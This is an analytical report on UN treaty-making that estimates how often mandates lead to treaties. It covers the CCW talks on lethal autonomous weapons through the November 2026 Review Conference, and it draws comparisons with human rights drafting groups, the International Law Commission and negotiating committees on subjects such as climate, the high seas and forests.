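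The text had a separate box for each main part of a possible instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In September 2025 the experts argued over how to characterise these weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. At the end of that session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research.

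The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate, set dates for the next sessions and scheduled the Review Conference for 16–20 November 2026.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They characterised lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The description excludes weapons if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts also agreed that states should use the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the length and area of an operation, and make it possible to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They agreed that states should guard against bias in data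 and AI models and against operators trusting a machine's judgement too much, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate told the same preparatory meeting that it fell well below expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and the group had deleted important paragraphs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted in a working paper that the experts had only reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war, and had not agreed on any specific prohibition. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but did not reach the final text, according to 日本時事新聞.

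The report showed that 128 parties could agree on a description of these weapons and on some good practice. It was weaker evidence that they could agree on a treaty, because the experts had removed much of what they disagreed about. The experts asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next.

### What governments wanted

The United States wanted a voluntary text. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could apply such a text at once, without waiting for ratification, and update it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

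Russia opposed negotiations of any kind, which the CCW would need to produce a treaty. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep such weapons under human control. The delegate wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and called it counterproductive to take the subject outside the CCW.

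In a working paper of 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest route to a protocol, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. They argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted a paper calling for a legally binding instrument under the convention.

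Peru's proposal fell between these positions. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer circulated a draft mandate that provided for a protocol, as the seven states wanted, but gave negotiators until 2028, with 15 meeting days a year. He drafted it as incoming chair of the conference committee responsible for the subject, so it was more an attempt to find terms every party would accept than a statement of Peru's own preferences.

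European governments disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven, and Austria's delegate warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", according to Løvold. Britain's delegate was more cautious, welcoming the experts' report and asking for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but not mentioning negotiations or a protocol. At the General Assembly, Russia and Belarus voted against negotiations.

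That vote took place on 29 October in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The other opponents were the United States, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained. Support had grown slightly even though the wording was stronger. A year earlier, 156 states had supported a resolution that mentioned only completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

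The 163 votes do not show that 163 governments want a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which could be a voluntary text. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference, is a better measure. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as states supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, so the number includes some that had not committed themselves. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its 128 members, which would be enough to win a two-thirds vote, but the CCW does not make decisions by voting.

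| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days before the deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | End of 2029 for a first version | 30 (10 a year) | 日本時事新聞 |
| Group of seven | A protocol | 2027 | 25 | 日本時事新聞 |
| Peru, as committee chair | A protocol | 2028 | 30 (15 a year) | Løvold |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 20 (10 a year) | 日本時事新聞 |

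The adopted mandate combines Peru's proposed deadline with the number of meeting days per year that the United States proposed. This gives the experts less time to meet than any of the three proposals would have.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the conference, the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they never formally reviewed how the convention and its protocols were working. The final document does not name the states that objected, but Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

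Løvold's newsletter also gives the most detailed account of the negotiations over the mandate, much of which took place in private. He openly favours a treaty, and some of what he reports is second-hand, but Jurist also attributes the failure to agree on negotiations to opposition from the United States and Russia. Peru's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording in a UN draft that states have not agreed on. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.

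Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, at first on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and later dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, although the second is close to the convention's own full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

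The parties also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September. Under the new mandate, the experts must write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They must consider whether that law needs further development. Their 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first sessions are on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The parties budgeted $348,700 for each year's ten days of meetings and added a full-time post to the convention's small support office.

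### Step forward or missed opportunity

Switzerland's ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". In a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the ministry described a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, the Swiss side also argued that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate.

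The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had ended without "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. It renewed its call for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. But it welcomed the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal.

The two readings differ because they compare the new mandate with different things. It is an advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write the instrument itself and can no longer avoid the question of its legal form, but it is a defeat compared with what most governments asked for. The Swiss description is also somewhat generous, because the agreed task is mainly to spell out existing law, and the parties removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions that would have made regulation an explicit aim.

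The CCW's record supports the ICRC's concern about the missing word. Whenever the parties have adopted a protocol from a group, they had asked that group either to negotiate or to prepare a text for a conference to adopt. The new task is close to the second kind, since the experts must produce a text and report to a meeting that could adopt it, and in that respect it is stronger than the mandate on anti-vehicle mines. But the 1994–95 experts knew they were working on protocols, whereas the 2027–28 experts must first agree on whether they are.

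Under the consensus rule, any government can block a recommendation in the expert group, and any party can block adoption of a protocol at the 2028 meeting. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could let one pass and stay out. But in November Russia objected to the word "negotiate" when no one was asking it to accept a binding rule, which suggests that the freedom to stay out may not be enough to keep states from blocking a protocol.

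## How often have UN working groups on human rights and international law led to treaties?

Since 1974 the UN's main human rights body has set up 23 groups to draft new international texts. Eight of them wrote a treaty, nine wrote a declaration and six are still working. The treaty rate of 35% is about three times that of the UN's expert groups on disarmament, mainly because the human rights groups were instructed from the start to draft something and most disarmament experts were not.

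The work of the International Law Commission, a standing body of 34 legal experts, used to lead to treaties even more often. States turned 14 of the 19 sets of articles it completed before 2000 into treaties. They have not yet done so with any of the nine it completed between 2001 and 2019.

### The human rights drafting groups

The Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, at first drafted texts in its full sessions. According to the United Nations review of treaty-making, it spent six sessions between 1949 and 1954 on the two human rights covenants. From the 1970s it usually gave the drafting to a working group. The Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission in 2006, has continued the practice.

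The table covers groups that drafted a treaty or declaration, or were asked to consider one. It leaves out sets of principles, such as the 2005 set on reparation for victims of abuses, and a declaration on people of African descent that an existing group took on as an extra task. Disappearances and the right to development appear twice because states adopted a declaration and later began work on a treaty. The last column gives the General Assembly resolution that adopted the text or, for open cases, the Council decision behind the work. For the two newest groups, the source is the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank that keeps a list of the Council's resolutions.

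| Subject | What the group had to draft or consider | Set up | Result by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Convention | 1978 | Treaty, 1984 | Resolution 39/46 |
| Rights of the child | Convention | 1979 | Treaty, 1989 | Resolution 44/25 |
| Visits to places of detention | Protocol to the torture convention | 1992 | Treaty, 2002 | Resolution 57/199 |
| Child soldiers | Protocol to the child-rights convention | 1994 | Treaty, 2000 | Resolution 54/263 |
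| Sale of children | Guidelines for a possible protocol | 1994 | Treaty, 2000 | Resolution 54/263 |
| Disappearances | Binding instrument | 2002 | Treaty, 2006 | Resolution 61/177 |
| Complaints about economic and social rights | Options for a protocol | 2002 | Treaty, 2008 | Resolution 63/117 |
| Complaints by children | Possibility of a protocol | 2009 | Treaty, 2011 | Resolution 66/138 |
| Religious intolerance | Declaration | 1974 | Declaration, 1981 | Resolution 36/55 |
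| Minorities | Declaration | 1978 | Declaration, 1992 | Resolution 47/135 |
| Right to development | Study, then a declaration | 1981 | Declaration, 1986 | Resolution 41/128 |
| Human rights defenders | Declaration | 1984 | Declaration, 1998 | Resolution 53/144 |
| Disappearances | Declaration | 1991 | Declaration, 1992 | Resolution 47/133 |
| Indigenous peoples | Declaration | 1995 | Declaration, 2007 | Resolution 61/295 |
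| Human rights education | Declaration | 2010 | Declaration, 2011 | Resolution 66/137 |
| Peace | Declaration | 2012 | Declaration, 2016 | Resolution 71/189 |
| Peasants | Declaration | 2012 | Declaration, 2018 | Resolution 73/165 |
| Racism | Convention or protocols | 2006 | Open | Council decision 3/103 |
| Private military companies | Regulatory framework | 2010 | Open | Council resolution 15/26 |
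| Business and human rights | Binding instrument | 2014 | Open | Council resolution 26/9 |
| Right to development | Binding instrument | 2018 | Open | Council resolution 39/9 |
| Children's right to education | Protocol | 2024 | Open | Universal Rights Group |
| Older persons | Binding instrument | 2025 | Open | Universal Rights Group |

Every UN working group on human rights or international law that has finished its work produced a text. Of the 45 subjects that disarmament experts took up, 31 led to neither a treaty nor a political instrument. Part of this difference is real, but groups that fail early leave fewer records, so some may be missing from the count, and some of the groups still open may have failed.

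| What the count includes | Groups | Treaties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Finished groups | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Groups whose mandate named a treaty | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| The same, set up by the Commission | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| The same, set up by the Council | 6 | 1 | 17% |

### Treaty or declaration

All 17 finished groups produced the kind of document their mandate named. The nine groups whose mandates mentioned a declaration each wrote one, and the eight that wrote treaties had mandates that mentioned a convention, a protocol or a binding instrument.

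In disarmament, the verb in a mandate was a better guide than the noun to whether a treaty would follow, but several human rights groups with tentative verbs in their mandates have still produced treaties. In 2002 the Commission asked a group only to "consider options regarding the elaboration" of a complaints procedure for economic and social rights, according to ESCR-Net's *Open-Ended Working Group on the Optional Protocol to the ICECR*. The Commission renewed that mandate in 2004, and in 2006 the new Human Rights Council told the group to write the protocol. The group held its last session in the spring of 2008, according to the Council's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group on an optional protocol* (2008). The General Assembly adopted the text that December. The groups on the sale of children and on complaints by children also started with tentative mandates and went on to produce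 treaties.

One reason may be that these three texts were protocols to existing treaties. The parent treaties already defined the rights and had committees to supervise them, so negotiators had less to settle. Five of the eight treaties are protocols of this kind. A new AI treaty would not have an existing treaty like this to build on.

The median group took about six years whether it was writing a treaty or a declaration. The declarations on minorities and human rights defenders each took 14 years, and the one on indigenous peoples took 12. The International Commission of Jurists' *Human Rights Standards* (2006), a study of how states negotiate such texts, says that the group working on the indigenous peoples' declaration made no real progress for several years, and that many indigenous activists felt betrayed. The study concludes that it is hard to predict whether a treaty or a declaration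 will be easier to negotiate.

Independent experts sometimes helped advance a treaty. In 2001 the Commission appointed an expert, Manfred Nowak, to examine whether existing law protected people from enforced disappearance, and planned to create a working group the following year. Nowak recommended a binding instrument. The International Commission of Jurists credits his assessment with reviving the negotiations, which ended successfully three years later. It adds that a sceptical or complicated report is likely to delay a new process. However, the Commission had decided on a working group before Nowak reported, so it was already somewhat open to a treaty.

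Experts had less influence on rules for companies. In 2003 the Sub-Commission, a panel of 26 independent members that advised the Commission, approved norms on the responsibilities of transnational corporations. The Commission declined to adopt them, and governments did not begin drafting a treaty on the subject for another 11 years.

### Why the Council has finished only one treaty

Two of the Council's six treaty mandates date from 2024 and 2025, so it is too early to judge them. The other three open mandates, on racism, business and the right to development, are 20, 12 and 8 years old. All eight successful groups took ten years or less.

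Some of the change reflects a wider loss of enthusiasm. According to *Standard Setting in Human Rights* (Mutua, 2007), both governments and campaigners were divided by 2007 over the value of negotiating new texts, and many thought the UN should concentrate on getting states to apply the existing ones. The Council has also created groups over the objections of governments whose participation the treaty would need. It decides by simple majority, and Western members voted against the mandates on racism, private military companies, business and the right to development, and lost. By contrast, the Council created the groups on complaints by children and on older persons without a vote.

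The clearest example is the business group, which the Council told in June 2014 to "elaborate an international legally binding instrument" on transnational corporations (quoted in Mohamadieh and Uribe, *Discussing obligations of States and businesses*). The wording was firm, but only 20 of the Council's 47 members voted for the resolution, with 14 against and 13 abstaining. Forecasters should therefore check the vote as well as the wording.

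The group held its twelfth session in October 2026. Beforehand, CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development agencies that supports the treaty, welcomed progress in that year's consultations but asked negotiators to put substance before speed in the next draft. It also called the European Union's engagement crucial. In Austria, two campaign groups complained that their government had been silent for too long, according to APA-OTS's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026). Negotiators also had before them a proposal for an international tribunal for corporations, as Huruy (2026) reported in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*. The treaty is probably not close to adoption, since its supporters are asking for more time and raising a question as large as whether to create a tribunal.

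The Council avoided naming a treaty as the goal of its working group on private military companies. Since 2017 the group's task has been to "elaborate the content of an international regulatory framework", without prejudging its nature. CCW parties used nearly the same wording for autonomous weapons in 2023. In 16 years of talks on private military companies, governments have adopted neither a treaty nor a declaration. The Council last extended the group's mandate in October 2023, for three years (UN Geneva, 2023). If the group has lapsed, it is the only one in the table to have ended without either.

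The draft covenant on the right to development has got further. The Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly in 2023, but the Assembly has yet to adopt it.

### The disability convention

Supporters of a treaty can also go around a reluctant body. In 2001, supporters of a disability convention saw little chance of getting a mandate from the Commission on Human Rights, so Mexico's president proposed a special committee in a speech to the General Assembly, according to the International Commission of Jurists. The Assembly agreed to set up a committee to consider proposals for a convention. People with disabilities made up about half the participants, and a fund paid for some organisations from poorer countries to attend. States adopted the convention in December 2006. Adding this committee to the 23 groups raises the treaty rate to 9 in 24, or 38%.

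Moving the talks to New York made it more expensive for organisations based in Geneva, such as the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization, to take part.

### The International Law Commission

The General Assembly elects the members of the International Law Commission and receives its drafts. According to the United Nations review, the Commission normally considers a subject in a preliminary stage and then gives it two readings, with no fixed length for any stage. The Assembly decides case by case whether treaty negotiations will follow.

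This count includes only drafts written as articles or a convention, which states could turn into a treaty without changing their form. The years in the first column are when the Commission finished its drafts. The years in brackets are the dates of the treaties or, in the third column, of the drafts.

| Drafts completed | Became a treaty | Has not become a treaty | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–99 | Law of the sea (1958), statelessness (1961), diplomatic relations (1961), consular relations (1963), law of treaties (1969), special missions (1969), attacks on diplomats (1973), missions to international organisations (1975), state succession to treaties (1978), state succession to property (1983), treaties with international organisations (1986), watercourses (1997), International Criminal Court (1998), state immunity (2004) | Arbitration (1958), trade preferences (1978), diplomatic couriers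 (1989), code of crimes against peace (1996), nationality after state succession (1999) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| 2001–19 | None | State responsibility (2001), preventing cross-border harm (2001), diplomatic protection (2006), shared aquifers (2008), responsibility of international organisations (2011), effects of war on treaties (2011), expulsion of foreigners (2014), protection in disasters (2016), crimes against humanity (2019) | 0 of 9 |

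Lack of time does not explain much of the drop. States usually adopted a treaty about three years after the Commission finished its draft, and only the state immunity convention took more than seven years. Seven of the nine later drafts are at least 12 years old. The General Assembly has mandated treaty negotiations only for the other two, on disasters and crimes against humanity, and it did so in December 2024. It set a deadline of the end of 2027 for the disasters treaty.

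The Commission itself has also become less interested in treaties. Between 2006 and 2022 it produced principles, guidelines, conclusions or a guide to practice on nine other subjects. Counting these as failed treaties would make the recent record 0 in 18, but that would be unfair because the Commission did not write them to become treaties.

### State responsibility

The Commission worked for more than four decades on the rules for when a state is responsible for breaking international law and what it must then do. In 2001 it completed 59 articles. It recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and consider a treaty later. The Assembly has considered the question about every three years since.

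Supporters of a convention say it would give the rules a firmer legal basis and could add a procedure for settling disputes. Opponents, including Britain, fear that a conference would reopen compromises that took decades to reach, and that a treaty with few parties would make the rules look weaker. International courts already rely on many of the articles as a statement of customary law, which binds states without a treaty, so governments gain less from negotiating one.

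The articles on state responsibility are counted as producing no treaty, but they have probably influenced courts more than several of the Commission's conventions have, so calling them a failure would be misleading. Anyone forecasting only treaties should expect a well-regarded non-binding text to reduce demand for a treaty.

### Crimes against humanity

Treaties already require states to prevent and punish genocide and torture, but no equivalent treaty covers crimes against humanity, which are widespread or systematic attacks on civilians. In 2008 a university initiative in the United States began work on a model convention and published it in 2010 after consulting more than 250 experts. The International Law Commission put the subject on its programme in 2013 and completed draft articles in 2019, according to *Options to Advance the ILC Draft Articles* (2022), a memorandum in favour of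 the treaty. The Commission recommended that states negotiate a convention based on its draft.

Austria offered to host a conference, and only 3 of the more than 80 states and other entities that commented in 2019 opposed moving forward. But the General Assembly's legal committee, known as the Sixth Committee, normally decides by consensus, and it only took note of the draft in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In 2021, 76 of the 90 states and entities that gave a view wanted a process to develop a treaty, four were neutral, and ten opposed either the process or the treaty. About half the UN's members did not speak, so the 84% in favour overstates support across the membership.

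The memorandum urged supporters to call a vote if necessary. It cited the Commission's draft on international watercourses, which the Sixth Committee approved in 1997 by 42 votes to 3, with 19 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted the treaty the same year by 103 votes to 3, but it did not enter into force until 2014 and had only 37 parties in 2022.

Supporters of the crimes against humanity treaty kept to consensus and gave opponents more time. The Sixth Committee held two extra sessions on the treaty's substance, in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024 the General Assembly opened formal negotiations, ending what Wetzel (2026), in *In Ergänzung zu Rom*, describes as five years of stagnation. A preparatory committee first met in January 2026, and the Assembly scheduled the negotiating conference for two sessions, in 2028 and 2029.

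The disagreements are now about the treaty's content. *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) reports that states had proposed 64 amendments by June 2026, only two of which listed disability as a specific protected category. That many amendments could slow the conference, but they also show that governments are working on the text. If states finish on schedule in 2029, the treaty will have taken ten years from the Commission's draft, longer than any of the Commission's earlier treaties except the one on state immunity.

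### Human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce a child. Almost every government agreed with that aim. The General Assembly created a committee to consider drafting one, and the committee first met in 2002.

The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to ban reproductive cloning at once and let each state decide whether to allow research cloning. Supporters of the wider ban refused to separate the two questions because they thought a narrow treaty would imply approval of research cloning. In November 2003 the Sixth Committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

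Governments then gave up on a treaty and worked on a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Each side could interpret that phrase in its own way, and Britain and China voted against the declaration. Unlike the human rights groups, the cloning committee had a mandate that included a convention but ended with a declaration. Governments agreed almost unanimously on one part of the problem, but they did not conclude a treaty on that part because some would accept it only with the rest.

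### The comprehensive terrorism convention

In December 1996 the General Assembly created a committee to write treaties on particular forms of terrorism and then to develop a comprehensive legal framework. Its talks on the first task led to conventions on terrorist bombings in 1997, financing terrorism in 1999 and nuclear terrorism in 2005.

India had proposed a comprehensive convention in 1996, and the committee took it up in 2000. Delegates agreed on most of the text, but not on whom it should exempt. One version exempted the actions of armed forces during an armed conflict, because humanitarian law already covers them. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted to exempt all parties to a conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation, so that the convention would not treat resistance movements as terrorists. Other governments thought this would permit armed groups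 to attack civilians.

The committee last met in 2013, but the Sixth Committee has kept the subject on its agenda. Under this count's rules, the comprehensive convention is an open case, although a forecaster could reasonably treat it as a failure. With the same members and decision-making process, the committee that stalled on this convention had finished three treaties that each dealt with a particular kind of act. The comprehensive convention required states to agree on who could be a terrorist.

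## How often have committees told to negotiate a treaty finished one?

Since 1990 the General Assembly, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Health Organization (WHO) have run 14 major committees with a mandate to negotiate a treaty on a global problem. Twelve finished one, and the other two, on plastics and tax, are still working. The completion rate is 100% if the two open cases are excluded and 86% if they count as failures. By comparison, a treaty followed on 11% of the subjects studied by the UN's disarmament experts, most of whom had no such mandate.

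These figures support the idea that getting a negotiating mandate is the hard step. But they also make the committees look more effective than they are, because states usually grant a mandate only when many of them already want a treaty. A list of committees also leaves out subjects such as forests, on which states never agreed to open negotiations.

### The 14 committees

Dating a mandate takes some judgement, and this count uses the decision that first required a body to write a binding text. For climate change, this was a General Assembly resolution of December 1990, which set the Rio conference of June 1992 as the deadline, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The committee adopted the text less than four weeks before the conference opened, and 154 states had signed it by the conference's close.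 The first date for climate change is the first session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

UNEP's governing council gave the biodiversity mandate in May 1989, slightly before the period begins. The count includes it because the talks started in November 1990, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly created the corruption committee in December 2000 but did not settle its terms of reference until January 2002, according to UNODC's *Travaux préparatoires*, the official records of the negotiations. Experts met between those dates to draft the terms, so their meeting came after the mandate.

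*Legal and Procedural Lessons From International Treaties for Multilateral Tax Treaty Negotiations* (Di Filippo, Tombolesi and colleagues, 2025) traces the tax talks to a resolution of December 2023. That resolution led only to terms of reference, so the count dates the talks from the General Assembly's adoption of those terms a year later. The pandemic agreement counts as a treaty because WHO describes it as legally binding, although states cannot sign it yet.

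| Subject | First expert or working group meeting | Negotiating mandate | Adoption | Result by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Nov 1988 | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | Treaty, in force 1994 | United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law |
| Biodiversity | Nov 1988 | May 1989 | May 1992 | Treaty, in force 1993 | United Nations |
| Desertification | None before the mandate | Dec 1992 | Jun 1994 | Treaty, in force 1996 | General Assembly resolution 47/188 |
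| International Criminal Court | 1992 | Dec 1995 | Jul 1998 | Treaty, in force 2002 | General Assembly resolution 50/46 |
| Persistent pollutants | Jun 1996 | Feb 1997 | May 2001 | Treaty, in force 2004 | UNEP decision 19/13 |
| Organised crime | Feb 1998 | Dec 1998 | Nov 2000 | Treaty, in force 2003 | United Nations |
| Tobacco | Oct 1999 | May 1999 | May 2003 | Treaty, in force 2005 | World Health Assembly resolution 52.18 |
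| Corruption | Jul 2001 | Dec 2000 | Oct 2003 | Treaty, in force 2005 | UNODC |
| Mercury | Sep 2002 | Feb 2009 | Oct 2013 | Treaty, in force 2017 | UNEP decision 25/5 |
| High seas | Feb 2006 | Jun 2015 | Jun 2023 | Treaty, in force 2026 | General Assembly resolution 69/292 |
| Cybercrime | Jan 2011 | Dec 2019 | Dec 2024 | Treaty, not in force | General Assembly resolution 74/247 |
| Pandemics | Sep 2020 | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Treaty, not open for signature | WHO |
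| Plastics | May 2018 | Mar 2022 | None | Open, more than a year past its deadline | Environment Assembly resolution 5/14 |
| Tax | Feb 2024 | Dec 2024 | None | Open, text due in 2027 | Di Filippo and colleagues |

The pandemic agreement is the least secure of the 12 successes. Governments left its most disputed part to an annex, which would set up a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. States can sign the agreement only after they adopt the annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that talks in September 2026 ended without consensus and that delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, governments recommitted to finishing the annex by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). If the agreement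 is left out as an open case, 11 of 14 committees produced treaties, or 79%.

### Other committees and other lists

The 14 are the best-known committees, and people may remember successes better than failures. One way to check is to add 15 others that the General Assembly or UNEP has set up since 1990. Eleven of these wrote treaties on the safety of UN personnel (1994), fish stocks (1995), watercourses (1997), terrorist bombings (1997), trade in hazardous chemicals (1998), terrorist financing (1999), state immunity (2004), nuclear terrorism (2005), disability (2006), the arms trade (2013) and nuclear weapons (2017). The committee on human cloning ended with a declaration rather than a treaty. Work on the other three subjects, terrorism in general, crimes against humanity and disasters, is still open.

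| What the count includes | Cases | Treaties | Rate without open cases | Rate with open cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 committees | 14 | 12 | 100% (12 of 12) | 86% |
| The same and 15 others | 29 | 23 | 96% (23 of 24) | 79% |
| Disarmament expert subjects with a negotiating mandate | 8 | 5 | 71% (5 of 7) | 63% |
| All disarmament expert subjects | 45 | 5 | 12% (5 of 42) | 11% |
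| Disarmament expert subjects where the task mentioned no agreement | 39 | 2 | 5% (2 of 37) | 5% |

The rate barely changes when the list doubles, so it does not depend on the choice of famous cases. It varies by organisation, and negotiating mandates have failed or stalled more often in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament.

Negotiations to strengthen the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also failed. The convention has no system for checking whether states comply, so in September 1994 its parties set up a group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, which could include verification. The group held 24 sessions from 1995 and had a nearly complete draft when the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The group never resumed its work.

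### Is the mandate the hard step?

The disarmament subjects allow a rough test because the list includes those that did not become treaties. States gave a negotiating mandate on about eight of the 45 subjects that experts studied, and five of those eight became treaties. The other three were tracing small arms, fissile material and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. This count leaves out the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which grew out of a working group rather than expert studies. Multiplying the chance of a mandate (8/45) by the chance of finishing (5/8) gives 5/45, or 11%.

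Of the 40 subjects without a treaty, 37 never got a mandate and three got one but have not produced a treaty. So getting a mandate was the harder step, even for weapons, where committees finish less often than in other fields. News of a mandate should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a treaty from about 11% to above 60%, and higher outside disarmament.

However, the comparison is biased. No treaty can exist unless states negotiate it, so subjects without a negotiating mandate will always have a rate close to zero. A mandate is also partly a sign of existing support, as the wording of the expert groups' tasks was. Supporters who forced a mandate through without wider demand would therefore probably not get the same results.

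Some mandates also fall between discussion and negotiation, as happened with the convention on organised crime. Ministers discussed a treaty in Naples in 1994, but support was uncertain. By April 1996 only 20 governments had given the Secretary-General their views, and some doubted that a convention was attainable. Poland then circulated its own draft. In December 1997, according to the United Nations, the General Assembly asked experts on organised crime for a preliminary draft of a convention. They met in Warsaw two months later and produced an outline of options. The General Assembly created the negotiating committee in December 1998, and the committee finished the convention within two years, though it needed 249 meetings over its whole life to complete that text, three protocols and the rules of procedure.

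For 11 of the 14 subjects, an expert or working group had met before the mandate to negotiate. Years of discussion are therefore common before a treaty, and discussion alone is not a sign of failure. But it is hard to tell which subjects under discussion will get a mandate. For about a decade, the high seas, which eventually got one, were hard to distinguish from forests, which did not.

### The high seas

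The high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, cover nearly two-thirds of the ocean. In November 2004 the General Assembly created an informal working group to study how to protect marine life there. The group could suggest options, but it had no mandate to write a treaty. It first met in February 2006 and held nine meetings over the next nine years.

The European Union proposed a new agreement early on, mainly to create protected areas. Other governments, including the United States, Japan, Russia, Norway and Iceland, thought existing treaties were enough. Developing countries cared most about marine genetic resources, the genetic material of organisms such as deep-sea bacteria, which companies can use in medicines and other products. They wanted a share of the benefits and argued that these resources belonged to all humanity. Countries with large biotechnology industries replied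 that anyone was free to collect them.

The talks progressed in 2011, when the European Union and the developing countries agreed to treat four subjects as a single package: genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and helping poorer countries gain skills and technology. Neither side could get the subjects it wanted into a treaty without accepting the other's. At a UN summit in Rio in 2012, governments promised to decide by September 2015 whether to negotiate. The working group recommended a treaty by consensus in January 2015, and the General Assembly gave the mandate that June.

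The negotiations were slow too. A preparatory committee worked on the elements of a text in 2016 and 2017, and a conference began in September 2018. The Covid-19 pandemic delayed its final session, due in early 2020, and a session in August 2022 ended without agreement. Delegates settled the text in March 2023 and adopted it by consensus in June, though Russia dissociated itself from the result. The treaty entered into force in January 2026.

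In 2010 this process looked like a failure. The working group had met for four years and agreed on little, and several major powers opposed a treaty. The process would have counted here as an open case with a discussion mandate, like cyber security today.

### Forests

Forests are missing from a list of negotiating committees because states never created a committee to negotiate a forest treaty. The United States and other rich countries called for a forest convention in 1990 and hoped to sign it at Rio in 1992. Malaysia and India led the opposition. They argued that forests are a national resource, and suspected rich countries of wanting to preserve tropical forests to absorb carbon without paying for it. Governments at Rio instead adopted a set of principles with "non-legally binding" in the title.

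They then discussed a convention for years, first in a panel on forests from 1995 to 1997 and then in a forum from 1997 to 2000. Neither body could agree on whether to open negotiations, and some governments changed sides. By 1997 the United States opposed a convention, while Canada and Malaysia supported one. In 2000 the UN's Economic and Social Council set up a permanent UN Forum on Forests and asked it to consider, within five years, "the parameters of a mandate" for a legal framework. The new forum never recommended one. In December 2007 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding instrument on forests, and states have stayed with it since.

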